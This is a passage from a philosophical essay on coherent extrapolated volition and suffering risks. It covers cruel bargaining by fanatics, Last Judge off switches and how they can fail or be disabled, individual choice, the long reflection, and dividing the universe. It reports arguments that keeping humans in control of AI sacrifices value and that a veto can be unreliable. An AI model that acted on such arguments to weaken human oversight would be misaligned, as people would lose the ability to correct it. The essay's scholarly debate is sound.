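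Technology could make these punishments far worse. Daniel retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man named Matt has to make Greta, an uploaded human mind, work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time so that she goes through months of solitary confinement in what are seconds for him. Matt has no particular wish to hurt her and only wants her to obey. Someone who thought she deserved punishment could leave the machine running overnight.

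### What a few fanatics could gain by bargaining

A cruel vote needs a majority, but cruel bargaining may need only a few people. In some versions of CEV, delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes and negotiate until they agree. An invented example shows the danger. Suppose that there are 100 delegates, and that if they fail to agree, a lottery gives one of them control of the future. Ninety-nine represent ordinary people, and any of these would choose a future worth 100 to everyone. The last represents a fanatic who would torture all the others, which each of them rates at −1,000,000. If the talks fail, each ordinary person can expect

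0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901.

The ordinary delegates would therefore do better to accept a guaranteed future worth −5,000 to each of them, even though everyone they represent would rather not exist than live in it. The fanatic's delegate will accept too if the fanatic prefers certain, moderate cruelty to a 1% chance of the extreme kind. In this sort of bargaining, people gain power by wanting terrible things for others. A delegate for someone who only wanted to paint the moon green could win almost no concessions, because the others would lose so little if he won the lottery.

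If several small groups of fanatics want different things, a slight change in how willing one of them is to compromise could also decide which group gets its way. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger in conflicts between powerful groups, where a group that does not care about suffering can extort concessions from one that does by threatening to cause it.

If the AI did nothing when the delegates disagreed, the fanatic would have no torture to threaten and could lose his advantage in this example. But the underlying problem is that his wishes about other people count in the same way as his wishes about himself. The people he wants to hurt have no special say over whether an AI should adopt those wishes, so a very intelligent AI could carry out the agreement exactly and have no reason to think it had made a mistake.

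### Superintelligence as a cause and a cure

A superintelligence could cause suffering in all of these ways. But Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering*, argue that it could also prevent much of it, just as it could either cause or prevent extinction. An AI that cared about suffering could stop a sadist from running a private torture chamber, and perhaps help wild animals on planets that no human would ever visit. Sotala and Gloor think some general work on AI safety will reduce s-risks too, and that there may also be safeguards that protect against s-risks in particular.

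DiGiovanni expects that making an AI's goals more like ours would reduce the danger from AIs that would create suffering minds whenever such minds were useful to them. But it would also make near misses more likely, and could give a cruel ruler a more obedient AI. He therefore doubts that this work reliably reduces s-risks overall, and thinks that research on preventing conflict between AIs may be a safer choice.

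Researchers disagree about how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor consider them comparable to extinction in both probability and severity, and Daniel thinks they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely than human extinction. Baumann points out that even if each scenario is improbable, there are many of them. For example, if there were five independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 2% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 10%.

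However, the routes from an extrapolation to an s-risk are not independent. Someone who is wrong about which physical systems can suffer could make painful hedonium, overlook the suffering parts of a merged mind, run conscious simulations without realising it, and exclude artificial minds that ought to count. Several of these outcomes are therefore more likely to occur together, but a single discovery about consciousness could also help to prevent them all. Such a discovery would do much less to prevent cruelty, because a torturer usually knows that his victim can suffer.

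## Rules that would let present people refuse the result

People who feared these outcomes would want some way to stop an AI before it acted on an extrapolation. But any rule that makes it easier to refuse a terrible future also makes it easier to refuse a good one, as the Americans of 1800 might have refused the America of 2000. The harm each safeguard does therefore depends on whether the result that horrifies people is in fact wrong.

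### Warnings from distant selves

Yudkowsky's original safeguard for CEV was a rule that distant selves could block a future much more easily than impose one. The more specific the future they wanted, the more agreement they would need. Hedonium is about as specific a goal as there could be, so almost everyone would have to want it strongly and clearly. The same would be true of merging everyone into one mind. Letting volunteers upload themselves would leave most of the future open, so it would need much less agreement.

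The rule helps if distant selves see a danger that people today have missed, but it could fail if those selves came to hate ordinary life. If they regarded separate minds as we regard slavery, for example, they could warn against one way of living separately after another. Each warning would need little agreement because it would exclude only a small part of the future, but together the warnings might leave merger as the only option.

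Yudkowsky removed the rule from the starting design within two days of writing it, because it could make the programmers' mistakes permanent. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would first have to compromise on how to remove it. He would keep the rule only if it did not obstruct later improvements. Without the rule, a large enough majority could rewrite the design and then order a merger.

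CEV would also take predicted regret into account. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This would prevent many futures that people would hate to live in. But people in permanent bliss would not regret it, nor would a contented merged mind, and hedonium might contain nobody capable of regret.

If the horrifying result is right, the original rule would delay it until enough people agreed to it. People who died before then would miss a better life, and everyone would miss it if agreement never came.

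### A judge with an off switch

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would inspect the predicted outcome and answer 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The programmers would choose her for tolerance and broad-mindedness. She would need to look beyond the AI's first act to the final outcome, because that act might be to write a harmless-looking constitution under which people voted centuries later to merge their minds.

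A judge who could say more than yes or no could shape the future to suit herself. With ten bits of input, for example, she could choose among 1,024 futures. Yudkowsky thinks programmers may always decline to take part in a future they find terrible, but may not use a running CEV to impose one they like better.

Programmers can also use repeated refusals to steer the outcome, by changing the design until they like the result. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence, and considers sixteen far too many. Arbital adds that if a dozen designs failed, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

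Suppose, as an invented example, that one design in ten is good, and that the judge approves 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Each attempt then has a 9% chance of producing a good design that she approves and the same chance of producing a bad one that she approves. If the programmers launch the first design she approves, the chance that they launch a bad one rises from 9% with one try to about 22% with three and about 48% with sixteen. To prevent the programmers from learning anything from a refusal, Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0.

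Yudkowsky asks whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future" and leaves the question open. He imagines a judge who sees the weeping parents of "super-infants" who never grew up to be human, and reads moral philosophers' wise-sounding justifications. He thinks this outcome would be terrible but does not trust himself to answer every such question correctly.

Most judges today would probably stop hedonium or a compulsory merger. A posthuman future would be harder to judge, since some of its inhabitants might be kind and recognisable and others incomprehensible. The judge could ask for explanations, but the more she learned, the closer she would come to being an extrapolated person herself. If she tried the bliss, she might approve it because she craved more of it. Arbital warns that even looking at the predicted future could be dangerous, because it might contain things that could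 take over the viewer's mind.

Yudkowsky says that if the programmers stop before launch, humanity will be no worse off than before. That is true only if people have time to try again. He thought a careless project might build a superintelligence first and kill everyone, so wrongly refusing a good result could lead to human extinction.

Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that an off switch does not remove the danger of giving an AI a bad goal. His three reasons apply to any judge. The switch might not work. Reckless people might remove it because they were certain their goal was right. Even careful people might disable it if it kept stopping the launch and they suspected a fault, while a rival was about to launch something worse.

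In his main example, the programmers extrapolate the judge first. Suppose they try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. The resulting mind knows that it did not come from a human. It feels so uncomfortable about overruling humans that it approves whatever they have started, including an AI that will hurt Steve. Steve does not understand the problem, so he does not object, and the AI has no reason to object because it is following its instructions.

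The example is contrived, but the problem has a simpler version. If an extrapolation makes most people love bliss, it will probably do the same to the judge. Such a judge could catch a fault in how the AI carried out its plan but not a fault in the extrapolation. A judge who had not been extrapolated would be more independent but less able to understand the result. Cederborg does not oppose having a judge. He compares the switch to a seat belt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it gives complete protection.

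Arbital also describes a check in which the AI would extrapolate the project's contributors and let them vote only yes or no on humanity's result. If they voted no, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's wishes if it had the power. This might stop a selfish majority from allowing people to own artificial minds as slaves, but it would probably do little to stop bliss or merger, which unselfish people might also choose.

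### Convincing the person at the start

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a fair argument in which the original person would have the final say. If the seventh Armstrong could not convince the first, the AI would go back to the latest version whose values the first could accept.

Another reader asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing him. The reader who proposed the test replied that neither side could use a method that the other would consider manipulation if he had all the facts. But an AI could supply all the morally relevant facts only if it knew which facts were morally relevant, and it would then hardly need to extrapolate anyone's values. The debaters might instead exchange only written "if–then" statements with probabilities. This would make hypnosis harder but also exclude the experiences that change many people's minds.

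Mild wireheading might pass such a test, since most people can see the point of an implant that relieves depression. Hedonium and complete merger probably would not. But a good argument can fail to convince someone in an afternoon even if it would persuade her after a million years of reflection. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

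The reader who proposed the test accepted that a committed racist could therefore pass it unchanged. That is a serious problem, because the rule protects the racist's contempt for other people just as well as it protects a decent person's love of her friends. An AI that tried to protect only the love would need another standard to judge between them.

A looser proposal limits the number of steps between a person's present values and the values on which the AI acts. With a limit of two or three, Armstrong might come to care equally about all living things but would not go on to destroy them. The racist could also change somewhat. But the limit means little unless someone says how large a step can be, since a single step might be one very long conversation that leads Armstrong to destroy all living things. The reader who proposed it would also let the extrapolated values change the limit later,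 so three steps could lead to a decision to allow three more.

Asking the final self to approve the procedure could make matters worse. Cederborg imagines an extrapolated mind called Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces Dave. A rule that accepted only selves who approved of their own extrapolation would favour Dave over a self who noticed a flaw in the procedure and objected.

If bliss or merger is best, tests of acceptance could permanently rule it out for anyone whose present values are too far from it. This is worse than delay, because the present self would still have to accept the result, however long the extrapolated self had to think.

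### Letting each person choose

People may not need to settle these questions for everyone. Those who wanted bliss, merger or life on a computer could have it, and others could go on living as humans. This would avoid the compulsory uploading that Yudkowsky imagined. If the horrifying result were right, it would also do less harm than a general veto, because volunteers could benefit immediately and only those who refused, and perhaps their children, would miss out.

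Individual choice works best when people can change their minds. Someone could try an implant for a month, switch it off and decide whether to continue. But a right to leave a bliss machine is of little use if the machine removes the wish to leave, and a person who had dissolved into a merged mind could not leave it. The rules could require several trials, a waiting period and a final decision made while the machine is off. This might prevent decisions based on a craving, but it would not undo a lasting change in someone's values.

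The option of living as a human could also disappear even if nobody were forced to give it up. Suppose that 1% of the remaining humans converted each year, none returned, and births only replaced deaths. About 37% would remain after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. The last humans would have lost the society they wanted to keep, and reserving land and resources for them would not restore it.

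Children cannot choose what kind of life to begin. Human parents give their children a human childhood, and posthuman parents might create children who had never been human. Yudkowsky suggests that future people might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become. This seems sensible, but other people would still be deciding for the child, and twelve more years of human life would give her friends and habits that made her want to stay human.

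Yudkowsky thought individual choice might be a good final arrangement but refused to start from it. If the AI gave each person only her own extrapolated wish, nobody could later change the rules about who counts as a person or how people may affect one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. A collective procedure could decide to give individuals control over their own lives, but he thought separate individuals could not return to one. When a questioner objected that the collective procedure still allowed coercion, Yudkowsky answered that choosing libertarian rules for humanity would also impose a view on it.

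This is a good argument against fixing every rule about individuals in advance. It is less convincing against one narrow protection, such as forbidding the AI to merge or convert anyone who now refuses. Without that protection, a collective mistake could eliminate the people who would otherwise correct it. The protection would have a drawback if the gains from merging depended on everyone taking part. For example, if only a complete merger could end war, a few people could keep that from happening by refusing.

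### Waiting before making irreversible choices

People who could not tell whether a horrifying future was right might postpone the decision. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Toby Ord proposes a "Long Reflection". Once humanity had made itself safe from existential catastrophe, people would take their time to decide which future would best fulfil its potential. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill suggests that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years, or that the period might last a million years.

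MacAskill would let AIs offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, but leave the judgments to people, at least at first. He is sympathetic to moral realism, but thinks it would be reckless to just tell an AI to find out what is right and do it. During the reflection, people could study bliss, link their minds temporarily and live alongside uploads. To keep other futures possible, they would have to prevent anyone from making irreversible changes. Somebody would need to enforce that restriction for thousands of years, and the new experiences might change the values of the people judging them.

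A delay of 10,000 years would take up only 0.001% of the time available if Earth remains habitable for a billion years. But with a constant population of ten billion and eighty-year lifespans, about 1.25 trillion people would live and die during the reflection. If bliss or merger were far better than ordinary life, all of them would have missed it.

Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA excerpts, thinks people often exaggerate the value of leaving choices to wiser descendants. Waiting helps most if careful and compassionate people control the future, but in that case they will already have avoided most terrible outcomes. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people gain control.

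In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", a society on course for a near-best future even if its members do not yet know what that future is. He warns that any utopia we designed today would look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants. If we reject every future that horrifies us, our descendants could therefore end up in a society they find abhorrent.

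### Dividing the universe among people who still disagree

In one of the earlier interviews, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. *Convergence and Compromise*, part of Forethought's 2025 series *Better Futures*, is more doubtful. It compares reflection to a walk. People who start together and walk ten metres in different directions will still be close, but after a hundred miles even small differences in direction will have taken them far apart.

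Forethought expects difficulties whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people may find the correct moral view too alien to follow, or avoid learning it in case it changes what they want. If it is false, there is no independent moral truth to draw people together, and even those who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best. Forethought also suspects that many people would find their idealised selves undesirably alien and ignore the advice those selves gave.

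People who still disagreed could divide the universe. MacAskill suggests giving each of ten billion people an equal share, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. Forethought describes a division in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, get all the other reachable galaxies. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) similarly proposes governing nearby space by present values and using distant space to produce as much value as possible.

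Such a division can satisfy both sides if they want different amounts. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach and people who love ordinary human life need only one. If hedonism is right, keeping that galaxy human would prevent a billionth of the possible pleasure, whereas banning hedonium everywhere could prevent nearly all of it. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks keeping humans in control could sacrifice enormous value, and guesses that a future optimised for a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that a future without guidance by wise AIs would have less than 10% of that. On these guesses, which nobody can test, people who rejected such guidance could lose more than 99% of what was possible.

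Division works badly when people care about what happens everywhere. Two groups that want to fill all of space with different things cannot both have most of it, though they might accept a mixture, such as minds that are both blissful and wise. Someone who found hedonium degrading might object to it even if it were far away, and a majority who agreed could ban it. Forethought lists such bans among the obstacles to a good compromise. Threats like those of the fanatic who bargains for cruelty would also be a danger, and the harm from carrying out even a few of them might outweigh the good from all the trading.

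Distance also doesn't protect the minds that people create. If designers filled a galaxy with craving by mistake, it would be just as bad for its inhabitants however far away it was. To prevent that, a rule against creating severe suffering would have to apply in every share of the universe, even where the owners objected.
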